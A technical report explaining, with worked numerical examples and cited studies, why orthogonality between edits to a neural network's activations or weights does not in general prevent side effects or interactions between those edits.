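# Does orthogonality in activation space guarantee that edits to a neural network do not interfere?

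## What an edit is and what orthogonality is meant to protect

Model editing means changing one behaviour of a trained neural network without retraining it from scratch. An engineer may want a language model to flatter its users less, give a new answer when facts have changed, or perform an additional task. The rest of the model's behaviour should stay the same. Many methods try to ensure this by representing the change as a vector or matrix and making it orthogonal (at right angles) to something that represents what should stay fixed, such as the direction of another concept, the stored inputs of old facts, or an earlier update.

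Orthogonality does not in general guarantee that the edited network behaves the same elsewhere. It keeps one number or one vector unchanged at the place of the edit. The behaviour also stays the same if it depends on nothing else that the edit changes and, for an edit to the weights, if the orthogonality holds exactly for every input that matters.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

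A neural network turns input into output through a series of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input position. In a language model, each position holds one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A simple layer multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and then applies a nonlinear function. For example, if the activation is (1, 3) and the weight matrix has rows (1, −1) and (0, 2), the multiplication gives (−2, 6). ReLU, a common nonlinear function, then replaces negative entries with zero, which gives (0, 6).

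In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. In the example, the stream goes from (1, 3) to (1, 3) + (0, 6) = (1, 9). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer "reads" from it through a linear map and "writes" to it by addition. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An attention head, one of the parallel units that move information between positions, often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate subspaces and not interact.

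That picture makes orthogonality attractive as a safeguard, but the same work points out a limit. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons cannot all write to mutually orthogonal directions.

### Directions, angles and null spaces

A direction is a unit vector (a vector of length one) in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept or behaviour. They usually compute it by subtracting one average activation from another and scaling the difference to length one. If the average is (3, 1) on prompts that show the behaviour and (1, 1) on prompts that do not, the difference is (2, 0) and the direction is (1, 0).

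The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation x = (5, 5, 1), it is 3 + 4 + 0 = 7. Because v has length 1, this is how far x extends along v. The cosine divides the dot product by both lengths, so it depends only on the angle between the vectors. Since x has length 7.14, the cosine is 7/7.14, or 0.98. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are orthogonal. The direction r = (0.8, −0.6, 0) is orthogonal to v, since their dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 + 0 = 0.

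A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually orthogonal directions. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) work with a dictionary of 65,536 features for a model whose residual stream has far fewer dimensions, so the features cannot all be mutually orthogonal. They cite Welch's bound, under which the average squared dot product over all ordered pairs of unit vectors in a set, including each vector paired with itself, is at least 1/m. For example, three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, meet the bound exactly. The dot product of any two different vectors is −0.5, so the average square over the nine ordered pairs is (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.25)/9 = 1/2.

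Near-orthogonality, on the other hand, usually arises by chance in high-dimensional spaces. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses random unit vectors as controls and relies on their being nearly orthogonal to the direction under study. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. A small cosine between two learned directions is therefore roughly what chance would give, and is weak evidence that the model keeps the two concepts separate.

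In this report, a projection is a linear map that removes the part of a vector lying in a chosen subspace. For example, the dot product of x = (5, 5, 1) with the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 7, so removing the part of x along v gives x − 7v = (5, 5, 1) − (4.2, 5.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 1). The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors it maps to zero. For the matrix D with rows (2, −1, 0) and (4, −2, 3), the null space consists of the multiples of k = (1, 2, 0), and both rows have dot product zero with k. In general, a vector lies in the null space of a matrix exactly when it is orthogonal to every row.

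### Edits at run time and edits to weights

An edit is any change to a model's activations or weights meant to alter one behaviour. Steering is a run-time edit. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write it as h′ = h + α n v, where h is the activation, v the direction, α the chosen strength and n a factor that makes strengths comparable across layers. They add α n v at every position of the prompt and the generated text. Directional ablation removes an activation's component along v, as in the projection above. *Steering the Language Axis* uses a variant that sets the component to its average value instead of zero.

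Steering shifts activations by the same amount for every input, while ablation shifts each activation in proportion to its component along v. Neither changes the stored weights, and both end when the code that applies them stops running.

A weight edit replaces a matrix W with W + D. This changes the matrix's output for an input k by Dk, so a well-chosen D can change the output for one input without changing it for another. Knowledge editing, which rewrites single facts, relies on this. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) treats the output matrix of a feed-forward layer (the part of a transformer that processes each position separately) as a memory of keys and values. The key is the vector that enters the matrix and encodes, for example, "The latest Olympic Game" and "was held in". The value is the vector that comes out and encodes "Paris". An adapter, such as the widely used LoRA, is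 also a weight edit, because it adds a small low-rank matrix, trained for one task, to a frozen model.

The two kinds of edit overlap. Ablating v from every output of W gives the same result as replacing W once with W − v(vᵀW), where vᵀ is v as a row vector.

### Two senses of non-interference

An edit can disturb behaviour that should have stayed fixed, or it can disturb another edit. Researchers measure these separately. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) measures the first kind with "strict edit locality", the edited model's average success on random unedited facts. Ong and colleagues steer one behaviour and score 67 behaviours, counting any change outside the steered one as a side effect. *SteeringSafety* (2025) squares such changes before averaging them, so an unplanned improvement counts as interference just as a harm does. This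 is right under a strict definition of non-interference, which requires that the output not change at all on protected inputs, the inputs on which behaviour is meant to stay the same.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues want interventions to be composable, meaning that applying one should leave the success of earlier or later ones intact. For example, if someone corrects a fact in a model and then compresses the model to run on a phone, the correction should survive. They score how well two interventions work together and, separately, how much the result depends on their order. Across 417 combinations of knowledge editing, compression and unlearning (removing knowledge on purpose), the order often mattered a great deal. Miller and colleagues state a similar aim for single features inside a model, which is that manipulating one should not substantially alter the effects of the others.

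The interaction effect makes this precise. Let f be some output of the model, such as the score of a particular next word, as a function of the activation x, and let a and b be two changes to x. The interaction effect is

f(x + a + b) − f(x + a) − f(x + b) + f(x).

The interaction effect is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the two separate effects. Suppose f multiplies the two entries of its input, the input x is (0, 0), and the two changes are a = (2, 0) and b = (0, 3), which are orthogonal. Either change alone leaves f at 0, so each would pass a test for side effects on this output. Together they raise f to 6, so the interaction effect is 6.

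Products of this kind occur in real models. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) traces interactions between interventions to attention, which multiplies activations together, and to the nonlinear functions between layers. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) apply the same four-term difference to activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another prompt. They prove that the interaction is zero when everything downstream is affine (linear plus a constant) over the range of the changes.

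That condition does not involve orthogonality. If f simply adds the entries of its input, the interaction effect is zero even when a and b are the same vector. Two edits with zero interaction can still do harm, because each can damage a protected output and the damages add up. Whether edits interact also depends on the choice of f. If two edits each raise a logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) from 0 to 1, and together raise it to 2, they do not interact on the logit. In a yes-or-no choice, the same edits raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 separately and to 0.88 together, an interaction effect of about −0.08.

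### The two identities

For edits to activations, the guarantee is a line of algebra that Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, set out before testing how far it reaches. If r·v = 0, then

r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x − (r·v)(v·x) = r·x.

Removing v leaves the dot product of r with x unchanged. In the example, r·x is 4 − 3 = 1 before the removal and 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 after it. Adding any multiple of v, as steering does, also leaves r·x unchanged.

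Orthogonality also keeps successive ablations from undoing each other at the place where they act. For example, v = (1, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8) are not orthogonal. Removing v from the activation (1, 1) gives (0, 1). Removing u from that gives (−0.48, 0.36), which has a component along v again. Removing u first and then v gives (0, −0.12). If the directions are orthogonal, both orders give the same result, which has no component along either direction.

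Directions found from data are rarely orthogonal, so researchers often adjust them to be orthogonal. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) takes a direction for giving in to unsupported pressure and subtracts its projection onto a direction for changing one's mind on good evidence. For u and v above, this turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8). The adjusted direction loses any effect the subtracted part had on the first behaviour.

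The identity guarantees only that the dot product of r and x stays the same. In the three-dimensional example, the ablation shortened x from 7.14 to 1.41, so the cosine between r and x rose from 0.14 to 0.71 even though their dot product did not change. Transformers rescale activations before each layer, so a change in length alone can alter the component along r in the next layer's input. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one of two orthogonal refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

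For edits to weights the identity is shorter. If Dk = 0, then

(W + D)k = Wk + Dk = Wk.

If W has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and k = (1, 2, 0), the output is (1, 2) with or without the edit D from before. Fang and colleagues stack the keys of all preserved facts into a matrix K₀ and require DK₀ = 0, which protects all of them at once.

This guarantee is much stronger than the one for activations. The whole output vector stays the same, so later layers, however nonlinear, receive the same input as before. If D maps every key that a prompt produces, at every position, to zero, the model's response to that prompt cannot change. But this condition is hard to meet. The edit above changes the output for the key (0, 0, 1) from (1, 1) to (1, 4), and an engineer cannot tell from the identity whether that key mattered. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia, which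 is a large but incomplete set.

The null space is also approximate in practice. Eigenvalues measure how much the keys vary along each direction, and since they are rarely exactly zero, Fang and colleagues treat every eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero. This approximation causes leakage, a change in the outputs for protected inputs. Suppose (1, 2.1, 0) is also a protected key, and the method treats its small difference from k as zero. The same D then shifts the output for this key by (−0.1, −0.2). Adam-NSCL, a training method built on the same condition, also approximates the null space, using the directions with the smallest singular values. *LibContinual* (2025) describes Adam-NSCL as strictly avoiding interference with earlier features, which would be true only if the null space were exact.

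### What each family of methods holds fixed

Concept erasure removes information about a concept from activations. *LEACE* (2023) sets the covariance between the activation and the concept's label to zero, so no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess. Its projection is generally oblique, because an orthogonal one would usually change the activations more than necessary.

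Gradient projection comes from continual learning, in which a network is meant to learn tasks one after another without forgetting the early ones. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) keeps each weight update orthogonal to the main directions of the inputs that each layer received on old tasks. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) keeps each update orthogonal to the gradients of the old outputs, which are the directions in weight space along which those outputs change fastest. Both methods leave fewer directions available for each new task, and Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) note in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* that such methods struggle or break down when the tasks' inputs overlap substantially.

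Some adapter methods don't need old data. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) confines a low-rank update to directions that the current weights barely use, then merges the update into those weights.

| Method family | What is orthogonal to what | Place | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | The added direction to another concept's direction r | Residual stream, at run time | The dot product r·x at that layer |
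| Directional ablation | The removed direction to r | Residual stream, often at every layer | The dot product r·x across each removal |
| Concept erasure | The rows of the projection matrix to the directions in which activations covary with the concept | Activations, at one layer or at each in turn | Zero covariance with the concept |
| Null-space knowledge editing | Each row of the weight change to the keys of preserved facts | Output matrix of a feed-forward layer | That matrix's output for those keys |
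| Gradient projection, by inputs | Each row of the update to the main input directions of old tasks | Each layer's weights, during training | The layer's response along those directions |
| Gradient projection, by outputs | The update to the gradients of old outputs | All weights together, during training | The old outputs, for small steps |
| Null-space adapters | The low-rank update to the directions that the current weights use most | The adapted weight matrices | The layer's response along those directions |

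Some methods fix quantities much closer to the network's behaviour than others do. Farajtabar and colleagues protect the network's outputs, but only to first order, so the protection weakens as the weights move away from where they computed the gradients. Steering orthogonally to another direction keeps the activation's component along that direction exactly fixed at an intermediate layer, but every later layer can still respond to the part of the activation that changed.

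## When orthogonality survives nonlinear layers

The identities for activations and weights hold where the edit is made. How much protection remains after later nonlinear layers depends on the kind of edit. An edit can change a weight matrix while protecting certain inputs, add a vector to an activation, or take a training step orthogonal to an output's gradient.

### Weight changes that are zero on protected inputs

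Suppose an edit changes a network's weight matrices from W₁, W₂, … to W₁ + D₁, W₂ + D₂, …. For one protected input, let k₁, k₂, … be the vectors that entered these matrices before the edit, and suppose D₁k₁ = 0, D₂k₂ = 0 and so on. The first matrix still receives k₁, because nothing before it has changed, and its output is W₁k₁ + D₁k₁ = W₁k₁. The operations between the first and second matrices, such as ReLU, therefore give the same result as before, and the second matrix still receives k₂. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the network's final output for this input is unchanged.

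Kong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning*, state this as a lemma about training. If every update for a new task meets the condition at every layer, the network's outputs on the data of all earlier tasks stay exactly the same. They credit the lemma to *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Adam-NSCL. *KUDA* (2026), a method for removing chosen knowledge from language models, uses the same argument to protect the model's other abilities.

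The proof holds for any nonlinear functions, because a function gives the same output for the same input. But the condition must hold at every edited matrix. If D₁k₁ is not zero, the second matrix receives k₂ + e for some error e, and its edit adds D₂(k₂ + e) = D₂e, which may be nonzero even though D₂k₂ = 0. Two edits that both meet the condition can be combined in the same network, because (D + D′)k = Dk + D′k = 0. They may still interact on the inputs they are meant to change.

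The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, an edit that changes a value from −2 to −1 just before a ReLU has no effect, because the ReLU returns zero for both. An engineer can't rely on this happening across thousands of inputs.

In a transformer, each matrix receives a separate vector for every token position, and the condition has to hold at all positions that can influence the output. Suppose the model predicts its answer from position 9, and the edit is zero on the vector there but shifts one number at position 4 by 2. If a later attention head at position 9 gives position 4 a weight of 0.25 and copies that number, the activation at position 9 moves by 0.5. Each generated token also adds a position, so an edit can leave the next token after a protected prompt unchanged and still alter the rest of the reply if the vector for one of the generated tokens lies outside the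 edit's null space.

In knowledge editing, the guarantee also assumes that the method has picked the right token and module for each fact, as Suresh and Hariharan (2026) point out in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*.

### Two orthogonal changes to one activation

Adding a vector to an activation changes what the next layer receives, so the induction cannot start. A Taylor expansion describes what happens instead. Let F be the map from the activation x to the activation at some later layer. Its Jacobian J is the matrix that gives the rate at which each later number changes with each entry of x. For small changes a and b,

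F(x + a) ≈ F(x) + Ja and F(x + b) ≈ F(x) + Jb.

The dot product of the two later changes is

(Ja)·(Jb) = aᵀJᵀJb,

whereas orthogonality at the place of the edit says only that aᵀb = 0. Every orthogonal pair stays orthogonal only if JᵀJ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which means that the layers in between do nothing, to first order, but rotate, reflect and rescale uniformly.

Even a linear layer can make orthogonal changes non-orthogonal. Suppose a layer adds the first entry of the residual stream to the second, so that (x₁, x₂) becomes (x₁, x₁ + x₂). The change a = (1, 0) becomes (1, 1), while b = (0, 1) stays the same. Their dot product goes from 0 to 1 and their cosine from 0 to 0.71. If the second entry represents a behaviour that should stay fixed, adding a doesn't change that entry at the layer of the edit but raises it by 1 at the next layer. This kind of effect can explain why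 Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one refusal direction weakened an orthogonal one in later layers.

The direction (1, −1) would have been safe in this example even though it is not orthogonal to (0, 1), because the layer turns it into (1, 0). An edit leaves an output unchanged to first order when it is orthogonal to the gradient of that output, computed at the edited layer. In a nonlinear network this gradient changes from one input to the next, so a single fixed direction can't represent it for every input.

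Orthogonal directions can also have the same effect. If an output is x₁ + x₂, adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) to the input raises it by 1. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) describes training steering vectors in sequence, each orthogonal to the earlier ones. Later vectors succeed when used alone, which the paper takes as evidence that alternative useful interventions exist. The vectors need not correspond to separate mechanisms, because one target can have several orthogonal solutions when the network is more sensitive in some directions than in others.

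So far the two changes have side effects but no interaction. To first order, a changes an output f by g·a, where g is the gradient, b changes it by g·b, and together they change it by the sum. Interaction appears at second order. Let H be the Hessian of f, the matrix of its second derivatives. Then

f(x + a + b) ≈ f(x) + g·a + g·b + ½aᵀHa + ½bᵀHb + aᵀHb.

Subtracting the separate effects of a and b leaves only the last term, so the interaction effect is approximately aᵀHb. Orthogonality means that aᵀb = 0, where aᵀb is aᵀHb with H replaced by the identity matrix.

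Whether orthogonal changes interact depends on the function f. For f = x₁² + x₂², the Hessian H is twice the identity, so orthogonal changes never interact. For f = x₁x₂, H has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The orthogonal changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have an interaction effect of 1, but the orthogonal changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have none. Applying (1, 0) twice also produces no interaction, even though the two changes are parallel.

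Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an exact version for changes of any size when f is smooth. The interaction effect equals aᵀH̄b, where H̄ is the average of H over the parallelogram with corners x, x + a, x + b and x + a + b. Its magnitude is at most the length of a times the length of b times the largest curvature in the parallelogram. Halving both changes cuts this bound to a quarter or less but the separate effects only by about half, so weaker edits tend to interact less relative to their separate effects.

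In language models H is far from a multiple of the identity. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, estimated the Hessian of a behavioural loss (the negative log-probability of a word that signals the desired behaviour) with respect to the steering vector. They covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, four behaviours and three layers per model. The condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue in absolute value, ranged from 50 to 3,727, whereas a multiple of the identity has a condition number of 1. They averaged over only 12 prompts per estimate, so the exact ratios are rough, but they are large enough to show that directions differ greatly in their effect.

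Their derivation splits this Hessian into two terms. One is JᵀCJ, where J is now the Jacobian of the logits and C is the curvature of the loss as a function of the logits. The other comes from the curvature of the later layers. JᵀCJ would remain even if every later layer were linear, because converting logits to probabilities is nonlinear.

Storing variables in orthogonal subspaces prevents interaction only as long as no later step combines them. Tracr compiles small programs into transformers and gives each program variable its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream. Each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 compiled programs for interactions between a component and the rest of the network. In 99 programs, every interaction effect was below 0.00001. In the other 30, some effects were larger, which can happen only when one operation uses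 two changed quantities at once, for example by comparing two counts.

### How transformer components mix orthogonal changes

An activation function can make orthogonal edits interact. For example, if y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and x = (0, 0), adding 1 to either entry alone leaves the output at 0, but adding 1 to both raises it to 1, so the interaction effect is 1. The gradient and the Hessian are both zero at (0, 0), so the Taylor expansion there predicts no effect. Testing each edit separately would also miss the interaction.

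The feed-forward layers of many current models also multiply values computed from their input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines four model families, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, in which each neuron computes two dot products with its input, passes one through a smooth activation function and multiplies the result by the other. If both dot products start at zero, changing only one doesn't affect the neuron's output, but changing both does, just as when an output is the product of two entries of its input.

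Interactions like these also occur across layers. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* reports tests on pairs of neurons in different layers of Llama 3.2 3B during an English-to-French task. Changing the two neurons by different multiples of their usual shift gave the strongest result. Some neurons that a first-order estimate had ranked among the 16 most helpful lowered the correct word's score when changed alone.

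**Normalisation.** Transformers rescale activations before most layers. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, while the simpler RMSNorm divides by their root mean square. Both divide every entry by a number that depends on all of them, so changing one entry can change the others. A simpler example is scaling to unit length, which turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). Setting the second entry to zero before scaling gives (3, 0), which becomes (1, 0). This edit is orthogonal to the first axis, but it changes the first entry after normalisation from 0.6 to 1.0.

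The deletion also interacts with a change to the first entry. When the second entry is 4, raising the first from 3 to 4 increases its normalised value from 0.60 to 0.71. Once the second entry is zero, the same change leaves the normalised value at 1, so the interaction effect is about −0.11.

**Attention.** An attention head gives each position a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 (the softmax function), and adds up content from all positions in proportion to the weights. Suppose the head takes a position's score from the first entry of its activation and its content from the second. Two positions both have the activation (0, 0), so each gets a weight of 0.5 and the output is 0. Adding (1.1, 0) at the first position raises its weight to 0.75 but leaves the output at 0, because the content at both positions is still 0. Adding (0, 4) there instead gives an output of 0.5 ×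 4 = 2. Adding both gives 0.75 × 4 = 3, so the interaction effect is 1. Raising one position's score also reduces the weight on every other position, including unedited ones.

With more conditions, exact protection is possible even here. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning*, adapt a frozen image model to new tasks by training "prompts", extra vectors that enter each layer alongside the image. The output is not simply the product of the image's vectors and the prompts, so making the prompt update orthogonal to the old images' vectors guarantees nothing. Lu and colleagues split attention into its two steps and require that each give the same result as before on old images:

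1. The scores between the image positions and the prompts must not change.
2. The weighted sum of the prompts' content must not change.

Both requirements still contain LayerNorm, which is not linear in the prompts. If the mean and standard deviation of the prompts also stay fixed, LayerNorm only rescales the update by a fixed amount. The two requirements then become ordinary orthogonality conditions, one involving the old images' features multiplied by the attention matrices and the other involving the old attention weights. Lu and colleagues use an approximate null space and penalise changes in the mean and standard deviation rather than forbidding them. This reduced interference but did not remove it. Compared with training the prompts without this protection, accuracy rose by 4 to 10% and forgetting fell by 9 to 17%.

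### Compensation after an ablation

When researchers remove a component from a language model, later components often make up for part of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described this for whole attention layers. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have explained the effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the correct word's logit, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the missing 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

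Part of the effect comes from normalisation. Let S be the number by which the final LayerNorm divides before the ablation and S′ the number afterwards. Rushing and Nanda derive that the logit of the correct word changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × (old logit) + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct contribution).

Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so S/S′ is slightly above 1 and normalisation slightly enlarges everything that remains. If the old logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. This is less than half the expected loss of 0.5, even though no later component has responded. In one head of the small model Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well, the ratio was above 1 on 91 to 100% of the tokens where the head mattered most, depending on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation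 accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair.

On one task, Ahmad and colleagues traced much of the rest to components that were already at work before any ablation. They asked four models whether short factual statements were true. One or two neurons per model, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the effect on the answer. They then moved the core in small steps from its value on a statement towards its value on the matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured how much each of 81 later directions, mostly neurons, contributed to the correct answer. They found 52 "counterweights", which contribute less to the correct answer as the core's signal gets stronger, and 16 directions that reinforced the core.

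The contributions changed almost linearly as the core's signal weakened. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. The contributions of a backup that switches on only after damage would have stayed flat and then jumped. In models with two core neurons, changing both moved the later components more than changing either one alone. For small changes, the combined effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects.

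Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to renormalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Both figures could be right, because the interventions differed. Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of whole heads on ordinary text, which tends to shorten the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues swapped single neurons between two natural values, which may not shorten it. Their result also covers only one task and one answer position.

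A later component that partly cancels an earlier one makes ablations interact even in a network with no nonlinear functions. Suppose an early component writes 4 along one direction. A later component takes the dot product of the stream with that direction, multiplies it by −0.5 and writes the result, −2, along an orthogonal direction. The output is their sum, 2. If the early component's direction is removed where it is written, the later component also writes 0, so the output is 0. Removing only the later direction gives 4, and removing both gives 0. The interaction effect is 0 − 0 − 4 + 2 = −2.

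This is consistent with the rule that interaction vanishes when everything downstream is linear, because that rule is about adding two fixed vectors. An ablation subtracts whatever component is present, and the early ablation changes how much the later one subtracts. Steering with fixed vectors at the same two places would produce no interaction in this network.

The same pattern appears in GPT-2 small, in a well-studied group of 26 attention heads that identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Replacing the outputs of all 118 other heads lowered this difference by 1.44 when the 26 heads were intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the 26 had already been replaced. Measuring the 118 heads only in the intact model would therefore give the wrong sign for their effect after the 26 were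 replaced. The interaction effect, 2.52 in magnitude, was larger than either separate effect.

### Training steps orthogonal to an output's gradient

Gradient projection methods that protect outputs work in the space of weights. Let f(w) be the network's output on one protected input, as a function of its weights w, and let s be a direction orthogonal to the gradient of f. For a step of size t,

f(w + ts) ≈ f(w) + t(g·s) + ½t²sᵀHs = f(w) + ½t²sᵀHs,

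where g and H are now the gradient and Hessian with respect to the weights. The first-order change vanishes and the second-order change generally does not.

The smallest example is f = w₁w₂, which is a network of two linear layers with one weight each and an input of 1. At w = (1, 1) the gradient is (1, 1), and s = (1, −1) is orthogonal to it. The step gives

f = (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t².

A step with t = 0.1 changes the output from 1 to 0.99, and a step with t = 1 changes it to 0. Although the network is linear in its input, it is not linear in its weights, because the weights of successive layers multiply one another.

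Taking many small steps doesn't avoid the problem if every step uses the original gradient. Ten steps of t = 0.1 in the same direction reach t = 1, where the output is 0. If the method recomputed the gradient before every step and kept the step length the same, each step would reduce the output by at most 1%, and the output after ten steps would still be above 0.90. But recomputing the gradient requires the protected input, which a method that stores only old gradients no longer has.

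*Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that the method of Farajtabar and colleagues causes no forgetting on the old training examples. The theorem assumes that the memory holds the gradients for all of those examples and that the network can be replaced by its linear approximation in the weights. Extremely wide networks come close to this approximation because their gradients barely change during training. In narrower networks, Bennani and colleagues found that the method forgot more because the gradients changed.

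### Conditions for exact preservation

- **A weight change** preserves the output on a protected input if Dk = 0 exactly at every edited matrix, for every vector k that the input produces there, at every token position and for every generated token.
- **A change to an activation** preserves an output if that output depends on the activation only through quantities that the change leaves fixed. Orthogonality to r is enough if r·x is the only such quantity.
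- **A training step orthogonal to an output's gradient** preserves that output if the output is linear in the weights along the whole step.
- **Two fixed changes a and b** have no interaction on an output f if f(x + sa + tb) is a function of s plus a function of t, for all s and t between 0 and 1. Orthogonality between a and b is neither necessary nor sufficient.

The condition on weight changes is the only one an engineer can check without knowing anything about the later layers. But if the protected vectors at some matrix span its whole input space, the only change that satisfies the condition is D = 0. Kong and colleagues consider an exact null space unrealistic to expect, and instead set a small upper limit on the change. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) likewise describes a method that limits the change on old inputs rather than preventing it entirely.

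### How a small error grows

An error that is within a bound at the edited layer can exceed that bound at the output. To first order, each later layer multiplies the error by its Jacobian. If each layer stretches the error by 20%, thirty layers turn an error of 0.01 into 0.01 × 1.2³⁰, or about 2.4. If the error instead lies along a direction that each layer shrinks by 10%, thirty layers reduce it to about 0.0004. The length of an error at the edited layer is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the output unless its direction is also known.

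Steering experiments by Azizi and colleagues show how uneven this can be. They split ordinary steering vectors into a component along the 15 directions of highest curvature and a remainder. The high-curvature component made up 1 to 5% of the vector's squared length. Steering with that component alone pushed behaviour the wrong way on 53 to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, behaviour and layer. The lower end is barely worse than chance. Subtracting the component barely changed the vector's direction (a cosine above 0.97) but improved results in generated text in all 25 conditions they tested. They did not study leakage from weight edits, but that leakage passes through the same later layers.

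If an edit changes several layers, each later layer's edit also adds to the error, because it was designed for a vector that the layer no longer receives. Kong and colleagues note that in continual learning, interference also changes the features that the method uses to estimate the next null space, so an error on one task weakens the protection during the next.

Text generation can turn a tiny remaining error into a large difference. If the two most likely next words have logits of 2.00 and 1.99, a change of 0.02 in one of them can reverse their order. A model that always picks the most likely word then writes a different word, and every later word depends on it.

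## How the choice of inner product changes what counts as orthogonal

Whether two vectors are orthogonal depends on the inner product used. An inner product has the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix for which vᵀMv is positive for every nonzero v. The dot product is the case where M is the identity matrix. Under the dot product, the cosine between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0.71. If M instead has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), the inner product of the same two vectors is 0, so they are orthogonal.

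### The same network in another basis

An engineer can often change the coordinates of a network's activations without changing its outputs. Suppose a layer with weights W = (2, 1) receives the activation x and computes Wx = 2x₁ + x₂. Let A be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). If the engineer replaces every activation x with Ax, and W with WA⁻¹ = (2, −1), the output stays the same, because WA⁻¹Ax = Wx. For x = (3, 4), the new activation is (7, 4), and both versions give 10.

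This change of basis turns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their cosine goes from 0 to 0.71, although the network still computes the same function.

Some edits have the same effect in either basis. Steering by (0, 1) in the original network raises the output from 10 to 11, and so does steering by (1, 1) in the rewritten one. Null-space weight edits also protect the same keys in both bases. If Dk = 0 for a protected key k, the rewritten edit DA⁻¹ maps the rewritten key Ak to zero.

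Directional ablation does not carry over, because the dot product determines how much it removes. Ablating (0, 1) from (3, 4) leaves (3, 0), which gives an output of 6. Ablating the direction of (1, 1) from (7, 4) leaves (1.5, −1.5), which gives an output of 4.5.

How a change of basis affects steering depends on what the protected vector r represents. If r contains the weights with which a later layer reads the activation, it becomes A⁻ᵀr in the new basis, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse, and its dot product with any steering vector stays the same. For example, the readout (1, 0) becomes (1, −1), which is orthogonal to the steering vector (1, 1). But if r is a difference between average activations, it becomes Ar, and the dot product can change. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that researchers often compare the two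 kinds of vector by cosine simply because both are lists of the same length.

Features can therefore be edited separately even when their directions overlap. In the rewritten network, the readouts (1, −1) and (0, 1) recover the amounts of (1, 0) and (1, 1) exactly, and adding (1, 0) changes only the first readout. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that linear readout depends on each feature's direction being nearly orthogonal to the other features' readouts. The directions can be almost parallel to each other if the vectors are long enough. If all the vectors have length close to one, accurate readout also requires the directions to be nearly orthogonal to each other.

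### Where the basis is free

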